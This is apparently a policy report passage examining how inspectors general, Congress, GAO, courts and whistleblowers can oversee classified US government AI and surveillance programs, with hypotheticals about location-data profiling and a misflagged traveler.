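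A standard of lawfulness still has one advantage over a supplier's limits, because elected officials make the law. Government lawyers also sometimes refuse to approve a program, as they did in 2004. The weakness is that the agency that wants to act interprets vague law itself, and specific rules leave less room for interpretation. A law requiring agencies to get a court order to buy location data would settle the first step above. The House passed a similar bill in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Nguyen likewise wants Congress, rather than the executive alone, to set the limits on domestic surveillance.

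The 2024 framework might not have stopped the protest list, since the agency could have cited its fear of violence. But it might have required an impact assessment and an entry in the list of high-impact uses. An official would then have had to record the system's purpose where an internal watchdog could find it.

### Who checks from inside

Four kinds of watchdog inside the executive branch could look into a program like this.

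| Watchdog | Powers | Access to classified systems | Independence from the president | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general | Can audit, investigate and demand documents, but not stop a program | Broad, but the defense secretary or CIA director can block an inquiry on security grounds and must then tell Congress why | The president can remove them after giving Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons | Trump fired about 17 in January 2025 without that notice |
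| Privacy and civil liberties officers | Review programs, handle complaints and advise the agency's head | Depends on the agency's head | Low, since they work for the agency's head | Hard to judge from outside, but at least one department has made deep cuts |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Reviews counterterrorism programs and makes recommendations | Broad by law, with cleared members and staff | Five members from both parties, but Trump has fired three | Too few members to act in 2025, with no clear sign of recovery |
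| Pentagon's Responsible AI Division | Offers guidance, tools and training | Patchy, because some tools are unavailable there | Low, since it is part of the Pentagon | Three of 10 posts filled in February 2026 |

**Inspectors general** have the strongest powers, and they can get results. In November 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General reported that two documents defining the duties of the Pentagon's central AI office were still drafts that June. The Pentagon published one of them within days of the report. An official from the inspector general's office told Federal News Network that the office's involvement had helped. But the documents were overdue paperwork, so the Pentagon had little reason to resist.

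A secret program that the president cared about would be a harder test for inspectors general. They wrote the fullest official account of President Bush's warrantless surveillance, but only after Congress ordered them to, and almost eight years after the surveillance began. In the protest example, an inspector general could demand the list, the broker's invoices and the legal opinions, but only if someone had tipped off the office.

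Trump's mass firing of inspectors general makes such an inquiry riskier for whoever leads it. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate the inspectors because he could have given notice and fired them again. He has since filled some of the posts with his own choices. They may be good investigators, but they know he can easily remove them.

**Privacy officers** may see a program before it starts, which gives them one advantage over an inspector general. The law requires the main security agencies to have a privacy officer, and the NSA created its post after Edward Snowden's leaks. But if lawyers have already approved the purchase of data, the officer has little to cite against it, and the agency's head can ignore any objection. The officers report regularly to Congress, so a serious objection might reach someone outside the agency. In March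 2025 the Department of Homeland Security moved to cut nearly all the staff of its civil rights and civil liberties office, which suggests that these offices have little protection.

In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an internal watchdog, concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records lacked a sound legal basis. It found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year. The board deserves some of the credit, but it published its report after Snowden had revealed the program.

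Trump fired the board's three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving it with one member, two fewer than it needs to act. In May, a judge ruled that two of the removals were unlawful, but the D.C. Circuit put the ruling on hold in July. Even a full board could miss the protest list, because its mandate covers efforts to protect the country from terrorism, and the agency could describe its program as ordinary policing.

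### The Pentagon's responsible-AI office

The clearest recent evidence on an internal watchdog comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which is outside the executive branch and works for Congress. From September 2024 to October 2026, the GAO audited the Pentagon's approach to "Responsible AI", which is meant to keep the department's AI safe, lawful and trustworthy.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* records that the Pentagon's central AI office lost standing in August 2025, when it stopped reporting to the deputy defense secretary. The department moved it under the official in charge of research and engineering, whose job is largely to develop new technology. The office's Responsible AI Division could employ 10 people, including an ethicist, but had filled only three posts by February 2026. Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest while the department restructured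 the office.

The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by then, and officials told GAO that the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). That is at least 126 uses for each of the division's three members. The military services do most of the checking themselves, but the division would still struggle to advise everyone who asked.

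The council meant to coordinate this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. It still has no charter, and GAO thinks it could lapse again without one. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

In the summer of 2025, GAO also surveyed 10 parts of the military about one AI project each. Nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to. But four said their project's requirements didn't match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. These results can't be generalized to hundreds of projects, and some of the 10 were at an early stage.

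The Marine Corps said that the tools for responsible AI weren't available on classified networks. The Air Force said that it had too little information about the data and workings of companies' proprietary models. A reviewer trying to apply the Pentagon's own guidance to a secret system could therefore lack both the tools and the information to do so. The public also can't tell how many such systems there are. In 2022, GAO found that the Pentagon's inventory of AI projects left out classified ones.

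Even a fully staffed division would have limited authority. The principles come from a memo rather than a binding instruction, as GAO's Alissa Czyz pointed out in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). They deal mostly with whether a system works reliably and who supervises it. A surveillance program could be reliable and properly supervised and still target the president's critics. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy also redefined responsible AI to include using models free of suppliers' limits on lawful military uses, so the division would have little reason to defend a limit like Anthropic's.

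The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but had done neither by October 22. On Hegseth's orders, it has also made large cuts to the civilian staff of its weapons-testing office. GAO warned that the office will struggle to oversee tests if the shortages continue.

Hegseth argued in a January speech that moving too slowly on military AI is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", and that the Pentagon's committees take months or years to make decisions. His complaint about delay is fair when a review holds up a useful weapon for years, but it is a poor reason to leave posts empty, because a short-staffed office also takes longer to approve a system that is ready.

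## Congress's oversight of classified AI

Congress is more independent than any watchdog inside the executive branch because the president can't fire its members, as he can an inspector general, and he needs its approval to spend money. Its main weakness is that it usually learns about secret programs from the agencies that run them.

### What agencies have to report

By law, the spy agencies must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of what they do. Congress used the same words for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1946. The duty covers significant planned activities, significant failures, and anything illegal. But agencies may take account of the need to protect especially sensitive sources and methods. The law also doesn't define "significant", so an agency's own lawyers usually decide what counts.

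Stricter rules apply to covert actions, which are attempts to influence events abroad while hiding the American role. The president must approve each one in a written "finding" and normally report it to both intelligence committees before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances, he can limit the report to eight people: the two parties' leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each committee. Within 180 days, he must either let the other committee members see the finding or explain in writing why he won't.

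Presidents have sometimes told nobody in Congress about a covert action. In January 1986 Ronald Reagan signed a finding on secret arms sales to Iran and told the CIA's director not to inform the intelligence committees. The committees learned of the sales in November, after a Lebanese magazine reported them. Congress tightened the law in 1991, but a president can still report a covert action late if he gives his reasons.

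The Pentagon can put its most closely held projects in special access programs. Even people with top-secret clearances need separate approval to see them. The Pentagon reports on these programs every year to the House and Senate armed services committees and defense appropriations subcommittees, and normally has to notify them 30 days before starting a new one. For a few "waived" programs, the defense secretary can limit the details to the chair and senior minority member of each of these four panels.

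A 2012 Air Force instruction, described by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks government secrecy, set out who in Congress could enter special access programs. Members of the defense committees could enter all of them except the waived ones. Members of the intelligence committees could enter only the intelligence programs, and everyone else in Congress needed the Pentagon's agreement.

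More members can review budgets, because both chambers vote on the defense and intelligence bills and members can read the classified annexes in secure rooms. Few seem to do so. The Boston Globe reported in 2006 that nearly all House members had chosen not to read that year's classified intelligence bill before voting on it.

### Following one AI system through the rules

Suppose a spy agency buys a model to summarize intercepted foreign messages, and finds more uses for it over the next two years.

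| What the agency does | What it has to report | What Congress might not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Rents chips to run the model | The cost, in the classified budget | What the chips are doing, if the budget describes them only as computing |
| Has the model summarize foreign messages | The project in general terms, if the agency considers it significant | How often the summaries are wrong |
| Tells the model to rank people as threats, including Americans who appear in the messages | Possibly nothing, if its lawyers regard this as analysis of messages it already has | That the ranking exists |
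| Gives the rankings to a military unit that chooses targets | The military program, to the defense committees | How the rankings affect the strikes, because one set of committees oversees the agency and another the unit |
| Has the model write propaganda for a covert action | The covert action, perhaps to only eight leaders | That a machine wrote the propaganda |
| Lets White House aides question the model directly | Possibly nothing | What the aides asked |

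The ranking of Americans is the most worrying entry. The agency needs no new money, program or intercepted messages to do it, only a paragraph of new instructions. No general rule requires agencies to tell Congress when they use AI or change what an AI system does.

The reporting rules date from a time when a big new surveillance effort needed many new people or machines, which would appear in a budget. An agency might now spend $200,000 or less on profiling 50,000 people, which is about two millionths of the request for the National Intelligence Program and too little for anyone to find by reading the budget.

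An honest agency would probably report the ranking anyway. The law is broad enough to cover it, and officials who hide things from a committee risk angering it before it sets their next budget. The gap matters most when an agency wants to withhold something and its lawyers can find a reason to call it routine.

More specific rules help only where they fit the technology. Under Section 702, the law that lets the NSA collect foreigners' messages from American companies, agencies must count their searches for Americans' communications. It is unclear whether a model that reads every message without searching for anyone by name would add to that count. In September 2026 lawmakers proposed a bill on monitoring the use of AI under Section 702, but it would not cover an agency that used the same model on purchased data.

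### Knowing what to ask

Members of Congress get access to secrets by being elected. Their staff have to pass background checks, and each intelligence committee has only a few dozen of them to oversee 18 agencies and offices. When the president limits a briefing to eight leaders, most of the staff can't attend. Senator Jay Rockefeller had this problem when he was briefed on the NSA's warrantless surveillance in 2003.

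Members of Congress need technical knowledge because a true answer can mislead someone who doesn't know what to ask next. Suppose an agency tells a committee that its model is 99 percent accurate at spotting terrorist plotters. The model screens a million people, 100 of whom are plotters. It flags 99 of them, but it wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 999,900 people, or about 10,000. So roughly 99 percent of the people it flags are innocent. A member who doesn't know to ask for the number of false alarms may leave the briefing reassured.

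Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment to explain technical subjects until it stopped funding the office in 1995. GAO, Congress's auditor, has since built up a science and technology team. The intelligence committees can also hire technologists, but AI companies pay far more.

Congressional investigators may have to work on machines that belong to the agency they are investigating. When Senate Intelligence Committee staff examined the CIA's harsh interrogation of terrorism suspects, they read the files on a computer network at a CIA site. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly accessed the committee's part of the network. If an investigator tested a classified model on an agency's own chips, the agency could likewise see which questions the investigator asked and prepare its answers.

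A member who learns of something alarming can't easily tell the public. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings, which let Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record in 1971. But a chamber can punish its own members, and one who reveals secrets may lose a committee seat. The intelligence committees can vote to publish classified information, but if the president objects, the full chamber decides.

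Most members who object to a classified program only hint at it in public. In May 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. He could not say that the NSA was using the law to collect their phone records, which Snowden revealed two years later.

### What refusing money can stop

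Congress's power over money works best against expensive programs. Lawmakers could block most of the spy agencies' $9 billion request for chips, or decline to fund the Pentagon's AI Arsenal. No lawyer could get around that by reinterpreting a word, and the president can't veto a refusal to pass a bill.

Congress used this power in 2003, after a public outcry, to cut off money for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research project that aimed to search huge amounts of personal data, such as travel and credit card records, for signs of terrorism. But the law made an exception for tools described in a classified annex, which the government could still use for foreign intelligence. Some of the work moved to a research group based at the NSA.

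Withholding money does little to stop an agency from putting chips it already has to a cheap new use. Congress can instead attach a condition to a spending bill, such as a rule that none of the bill's money may pay for ranking Americans by their political views. The rule would apply however little the ranking cost, but someone would still have to find out that an agency had broken it.

Talks in December 2026 showed that conditions like this are politically possible even for war funding. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that Senate Republicans were becoming more open to a Democratic proposal that could block money for offensive operations against Iran while paying for new munitions. The munitions funding made the deal attractive to people who might have opposed the limit alone. Congress could similarly pair a limit on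 surveillance with money for chips that the agencies want.

The size of the bills makes a complete refusal harder. The Senate's defense spending bill provides nearly $1.1 trillion for the Pentagon and the spy agencies, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. Few members would vote against a bill that includes soldiers' pay to stop one AI system they can't describe in public.

### Military AI in the defense bill

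In June 2026 several members of Congress, mostly Democrats, proposed bills on military AI. The one that got furthest came from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, who introduced it on June 8. Within days, the Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee added much of it to its draft of the yearly defense authorization bill, along with large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

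The committee supported autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports. In return it wanted the following rules:

- Operators must be able to supervise a system, step in, and take manual control if it fails.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.
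- The Pentagon must keep its existing review process for autonomous weapons, and test the weapons in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt.
- A central database must record failures, unintended behavior and near misses.
- Nobody may use AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Kelly aimed to keep humans in charge of lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The committee's rules would go further than the Pentagon's current directive because they would be law, which Hegseth couldn't rewrite. He can rewrite the directive, as NSPM-11 told him to do. Investigators could also consult the records and the database after an accident, including one on a classified system if Congress got access to the entries.

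The rules would do less to restrain an executive who wanted to use AI against the public. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the rival Democratic proposals. The text also leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. It gives more work to the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, whose budget the administration wanted to cut by two-thirds. In July, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) warned in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that important gaps remained in Congress's efforts to protect civilians.

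The House passed its own defense authorization bill in July by 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee, which wrote the bill, promoted it as a way of carrying out the president's program. The committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page includes a document called "Implementing President Trump's Peace Through Strength Agenda". A committee that describes its job this way may be slow to look for abuses. Party loyalty has limits, though. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreement and frustration between Congress and the Pentagon.

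Neither version was law on December 3. That day the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, took a first step toward combining the defense authorization with a temporary spending bill, because government funding was due to run out on December 11. Rosenberg and Rainey reported that negotiators might release the text that weekend. Until they released it, negotiators could still remove the Senate's AI rules.

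The intelligence authorization bill may depend on the defense bill, since Congress has usually passed it as part of that bill in recent years. Apart from AI, the House version's priorities include financial accountability and reforms to oversight, according to Vance. Those reforms could matter more than the AI sections if they made agencies report more of what they do with software.

The House language on data centers at military bases is in a separate $1.07 trillion defense spending bill, which the Appropriations Committee approved 34 to 27 in June, Picon reported. The language could help Congress learn who wants to build on Army land and on what terms. It would reveal much less about classified AI, because a review of a lease can't show what programs a tenant will run ten years later.

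### A request from the minority

On October 29 two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House for a closed-door briefing on President Trump's use of AI. They cited press reports that in December 2025 Trump had spent hours in the Oval Office talking to Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, and had asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of Nicolás Maduro. American forces captured Maduro the following month.

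Raskin and Garcia also pointed to two military incidents that they considered misuses of AI. One was a strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed 123 children. In the other, the military prepared to intercept a ship it had misidentified, which they said could have started a war with China. *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that they wanted to know which companies supplied the White House's AI, who could see the data, and whether staff were saving the questions and answers. They asked for the briefing by November 11.

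They could not compel it, because both were ranking members, the senior members of the minority party on their committees, and the majority controls subpoenas. Under its 2012 instruction, the Air Force would treat a member who asked for records without a committee's backing like any other requester. This was the usual executive branch view, and the Justice Department took a similar position on individual members' requests in 2017.

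The reporting rules also don't clearly cover a president's conversation with a chatbot, which is hard to classify as an intelligence activity, a covert action or a special access program and costs almost nothing. Yet such a conversation could influence a decision to use force. Raskin and Garcia relied instead on the Presidential Records Act, arguing that the questions and answers belong to the public. That law might preserve evidence for a later investigation, but it wouldn't have given Congress any warning before the Venezuela operation.

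Agencies have similar discretion over their own records. The National Archives says they should keep AI exchanges they rely on to make decisions, but Wilkinson explains that agencies judge for themselves when an exchange is important enough to keep. An official who asks a model ten questions before ordering a strike might save all ten exchanges or only the final memo. If the official saves only the memo, a committee can't tell whether the model's answers gave reasons for doubt that the official ignored.

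### Auditors at a locked door

GAO could do some of the detailed work that committees lack the staff for, as it did in its audit of responsible AI at the Pentagon. Its auditors include people with security clearances. It can demand records from most agencies and can usually sue if they refuse.

GAO has much less power over the spy agencies. It can't sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The Justice Department argued in 1988 that Congress meant the intelligence committees to oversee this work and left no role for GAO. A 2010 law required the director of national intelligence to write rules on GAO's access. Under those rules, agencies should generally cooperate but can withhold information about their core intelligence work, which probably would include the most sensitive AI.

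Congress hasn't always used the access it had. In 2008 the head of GAO told a Senate hearing that his office still had space at the NSA but wasn't using it, because nobody in Congress was asking for reviews there.

Agencies can limit what GAO finds out by resisting its investigations, as a dispute over the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) shows. Trump set up DOGE in January 2025 to cut spending and staff, and its members sought access to government databases. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that GAO examined six agencies but couldn't establish how far that access went or whether DOGE had followed security rules, because the agencies withheld records it needed. Two of them also disputed GAO's authority to investigate at all.

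The refusals show that an executive can keep an auditor from finding out, for more than a year, who entered a system and what they could see there, though this doesn't prove that DOGE misused anything. Anyone investigating a secret AI program would start with the same questions, and would have weaker legal rights if a spy agency ran the program.

Going to court might not have helped. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed GAO's lawsuit for records of an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney, ruling that the head of GAO had no standing to sue. GAO did not appeal. Its best remaining option is to report publicly that an agency refused to cooperate and let Congress decide whether to cut the agency's budget.

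### January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections and will take control on January 3. Hakeem Jeffries is expected to become speaker of the House. In *After Good Faith*, Curlee (2026) wants the new Congress to demand answers about what she calls an assault on the intelligence community.

The new majority can investigate without the president's signature. Its committee chairs will decide which hearings to hold, whom to subpoena and which experts to hire. A request like the one from Raskin and Garcia could be reissued as a subpoena. Committees can ask GAO to review the NSA again, and the defense and intelligence panels can compare what agencies have told them, which might close some of the gaps between the panels.

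The Senate also confirms the president's nominees. Rosenberg and Rainey cite a Washington Post report that Trump has asked allies who could replace Hegseth. If he nominates someone, senators could withhold their votes until the nominee promises to give the defense committees the Pentagon's unpublished AI rules. A promise made under oath at a hearing is hard to enforce, but a secretary who broke it would have to face the same senators over the next budget.

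Subpoenas can be slow to enforce. Congress needs the Justice Department, which answers to the president, to prosecute an official who ignores one, and civil lawsuits can take years. In April 2019 a House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel. He testified in June 2021, after Trump had left office. A similar delay for a subpoena issued in January 2027 would outlast Trump's current term.

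Democrats may also have other priorities. Nearly three in four voters told pollsters that the Iran war was a major factor in their choice, so the first big investigations are likely to be about the war. Those investigations could still examine classified AI if committees pursue the school strike and the misidentified ship, because they would need to see what information the people in charge got from the software.

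A new legal duty to report AI systems would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. So would a law requiring warrants for purchased data, or one taking back money that Congress has already approved. Most bills also need 60 votes to get through the Senate.

Congress is most likely to override a veto of a bill that both parties badly want. It overrode only one veto in Trump's first term, on a defense authorization bill, and Republicans controlled the Senate at the time. Binding rules on classified AI therefore have a better chance of becoming law as part of the yearly defense bill than as a separate bill.

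Committees can also write instructions into the reports that accompany spending bills, for example telling an agency to brief them every three months on any AI system that ranks Americans. These instructions don't need the president's approval and usually aren't legally binding. Agencies tend to follow them anyway, because the same committees will decide their funding next year.

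## Courts, whistleblowers and the press

A court doesn't need the majority party's support to order the government to stop harming a particular person. But judges can rule only on cases that somebody brings, and a person harmed by classified AI may never get a judge to consider whether the government broke the law.

### When a classified model flags a traveler

Suppose an American engineer often writes to a cousin in Turkey. The NSA collects the cousin's messages, and a classified model mistakes the two men's jokes about a football match for a plan to attack a stadium. From then on, border officers question the engineer for hours whenever he flies home and copy the data on his phone. He wants a judge to order the government to correct the mistake.

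His first problem is that he doesn't know about the model. The officers don't have to explain why they stopped him. He can complain to the Department of Homeland Security, but its reply will generally neither confirm nor deny that he is on a watch list. He may blame his surname or bad luck and never suspect that a model was involved.

Someone who suspects secret surveillance has to prove standing, the right to bring a case in federal court, by showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702, fearing that the NSA would intercept their conversations with people abroad. The Supreme Court ruled against them five to four, holding that a future harm must be "certainly impending". It said their fear rested on a chain of guesses: that the government would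 target their contacts, use Section 702 rather than another law, get a court's approval, succeed in intercepting the messages, and catch the challengers' own words.

The engineer is better off than they were because he can prove that officers stopped him, but he still can't show that a model was the reason. The Supreme Court had one good argument for being so strict, which was that a terrorist could otherwise sue to find out whether he was under surveillance.

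The government's next defense is the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). An Air Force bomber had crashed during a test of secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board wanted the accident report. The Court let the Air Force withhold the report and did not read it first. When the report became public decades later, it contained a description of maintenance failures and almost nothing about the equipment.

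Two Supreme Court decisions in 2022 left the state secrets privilege strong. In *United States v. Zubaydah*, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about a secret prison in Poland. Journalists and a European court had already described the prison, but the Court let the government refuse to confirm that it existed. In *FBI v. Fazaga*, Muslim men in California said that the FBI had spied on them because of their religion. A lower court had held that surveillance law required a judge to examine the secret evidence in private instead of dismissing their claims. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this law did not displace the privilege, but left open whether the privilege should end the case.

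A plaintiff can overcome the standing problem and still lose. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had technical evidence that the NSA was copying some of its communications. An appeals court thought this evidence was enough for the case to survive the challenge to standing, but ended the case in 2021 because the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets.

Even if the engineer's case survives, the judge may trust the government's account. In the Miller Center excerpt, Deeks writes that judges rarely assign blame in national security cases, because they defer to the executive and don't know the technology well. They have more reason to defer when the model is secret, because they may be unable to consult an independent expert who has a security clearance.

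The engineer would still have some hope. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, was unable to board a flight in San Francisco in January 2005. She sued, and a trial in December 2013 revealed that an FBI agent had filled in a form incorrectly. She won, nine years after the mistake. But her lawyers had the form and could question the agent, while a model's mistake may leave no evidence that is as easy to find.

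A foreign traveler would have even less chance, because American courts seldom review visa refusals. A 2024 law requires procedures that let agencies check any foreigner being processed for travel to the United States against Section 702 data. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has upheld the NSA's procedures for this, according to ODNI.

### A court that usually hears one side

The surveillance court can examine a program without waiting for someone like the engineer to sue. Congress created it in 1978 to approve surveillance of individuals inside the United States. The government has to show probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent.

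Under Section 702, added in 2008, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the court a yearly certification, with rules for choosing foreign targets, protecting Americans' information and searching what the agencies have collected. The court approves the rules but not the individual targets, of whom there were about 350,000 in 2025. It would therefore not have reviewed the NSA's decision to target the engineer's cousin.

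The government is normally the only party before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. A 2024 law requires the court to appoint at least one outside adviser for its yearly review of Section 702 surveillance, unless it finds that this would be inappropriate or cause too much delay. The adviser should know about both privacy and intelligence. Only the government can appeal the court's decision, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains. Congress may be unable to give advisers the right to appeal, because they have suffered no injury and so lack standing. The 2024 law also lets congressional leaders and the heads of four committees attend hearings or send staff.

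### Does its review reach AI?

The court has reviewed software that was probably AI, though most of the details are withheld from the published rulings. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a Texas Law Review article, traces how the court reviewed it.

In 2023 the NSA changed its rules to separate "processing" from searching. Processing includes anything a machine does on its own to "identify, curate, label, or organize" messages, as long as it doesn't show them to a person or use them for an investigation. Analysts need a written reason based on facts to search, but processing requires none. The court approved the change, reasoning that inspecting or using information harms privacy, whether a person or an algorithm does it. The following year it approved a CIA system that mines messages as they arrive but returns results only when an analyst runs a search.

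Under these rules, a model could label the engineer's messages "possible attack planning" overnight without anyone having to justify the label. If the model then sent his name to border officers by itself, the stricter rules should apply. It is unclear whether they apply when an analyst searches for attack plans in Turkey and the label puts the engineer's messages at the top of the results. The analyst has justified the search, but nobody has justified the label that led the analyst to him.

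Restore the Fourth, a privacy group, warns in *Why bother querying FISA databases when you can prompt instead* (2026) that AI could make rules about individual searches irrelevant. The surveillance court seems more alert to this risk than the group fears. On March 17, 2026, it renewed Section 702 surveillance for a year but objected to tools that the FBI, the NSA and other agencies used to filter data they already had. The New York Times reported that the judge considered narrowing results to one American's messages equivalent to searching for that American, which is subject to stricter limits. If so, the court judges a tool by what it does, whatever the agency calls it. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) could not confirm the Times's account of the judge's reasoning, but obtained government talking points that acknowledged the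 court's concerns.

The court learned of this kind of problem late, though. The FBI had already shut down an earlier filter after the Justice Department found that it ran searches without enough records to show whether they were proper. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits, argues that the published search counts for 2025 are therefore incomplete. The FBI reported 7,413 searches for Americans' information that year, up from 5,518 the year before but far below the 119,383 reported for 2022.

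The court also has no authority over the data that agencies buy from brokers, or over most collection abroad. The agency that built the list of protesters from purchased location data would not have needed the court's approval.

### Surveillance under an expired law

Congress let Section 702 expire on June 12, 2026, but the surveillance has continued. Existing orders remain valid until March 17, 2027, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Democratic support for renewal had collapsed after Trump put Bill Pulte, a loyal housing official, temporarily in charge of the intelligence director's office.

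Some of that support has returned. The top Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want to renew the law before the new Congress meets. Senator Ron Wyden and many privacy groups want a warrant requirement for searches about Americans before any renewal. In mid-November it was still unsettled whether the annual defense bill would include a renewal, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

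If Congress passes nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target whose messages it collects inside the United States. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) describes a letter in which two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap "if necessary". Such an order would revive the dispute over whether a president can authorize this surveillance without court approval. Letting the law expire could therefore weaken judicial oversight, which many of the law's critics want to strengthen.

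Members of Congress have had to debate all this without a public version of the March ruling. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, reports that the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked in April for the ruling's release within 15 days. The previous year's ruling came out after about six months, but this one was still unpublished in early December, more than eight months after the court issued it.

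### Where courts do work

Courts restrain secret programs best when the government needs something from a court, such as a conviction in a criminal trial. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge examine secret evidence and approve a summary for the defense. If the government won't disclose what a fair trial requires, the judge can dismiss the charges.

Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn man accused of trying to support terrorists abroad, got further than most civil plaintiffs. After he pleaded guilty, the government told him that some of its evidence came from Section 702 surveillance. In a decision made public in early 2025, a federal court held that the government generally needs a warrant to search that data for information about an American or a permanent resident, as the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* explains.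 He still lost because the judge found that the agents had believed in good faith that their searches were legal.

The surveillance court has repeatedly reached the opposite conclusion about warrants. Having a defense lawyer present may help explain the difference, though one case can't prove it. The Texas Law Review article finds the surveillance court's reasoning stronger, because targeting rules already limit what the databases contain.

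A criminal case helps only the defendant. The engineer has not been charged, so nobody has to tell him anything. Even a defendant may not learn about the model if investigators get a lead from it and then build the case from other evidence.

Companies can challenge the government in court more easily because they know what it has ordered them to do, which is why Anthropic could challenge its exclusion. A company ordered to hand over messages under Section 702 can object before the surveillance court, and in 2024 two providers privately warned that they would stop complying if the law lapsed. It has now lapsed, but their existing orders remain enforceable, and the court can hold a company that disobeys in contempt. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, found that people on all sides expected challenges to fail. A company also can't object to analysis it never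 sees, such as what a model does with the messages afterwards.

Anyone can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act and can sue if an agency refuses, without having to prove harm. However, the law exempts properly classified information, and an agency can refuse even to say whether a record exists. Judges may inspect the documents themselves, but they usually accept an agency's sworn explanation.

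These suits still produce some useful information. In April 2026 the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, described FBI records it had obtained by suing. The records were heavily edited, but some showed continuing violations in searches of Section 702 data. For AI, a second exemption, which protects companies' trade secrets, may matter almost as much. Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia*, told a House subcommittee that government and corporate secrecy can together keep a system's training data and decisions from plaintiffs and independent auditors.

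### Reporting abuse from inside

An employee who sees the engineer's file could reveal what he can't find out. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 provides a lawful route:

1. The employee or contractor reports an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of law, to an inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible.
3. If it does, the agency's head has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees.
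4. If the inspector general rejects or misstates the complaint, the employee can go to the committees directly, but has to tell the inspector general first and follow the agency's security instructions.

Employees can also take lesser concerns to an inspector general. The law doesn't protect employees who give classified information to a reporter, and anyone charged under the Espionage Act for doing so can't argue in their defense that the public needed to know.

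Whistleblowers who use legal channels depend on officials who may be involved in the wrongdoing. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting intelligence director withheld it from Congress after the Justice Department said the president's conduct was not an "urgent concern" under the whistleblower law. Congress found out because the inspector general told its intelligence committees that a complaint existed. Trump fired him the following April. Congress later broadened the definition of an urgent concern, but it can't stop a president from replacing the official who receives the complaint.

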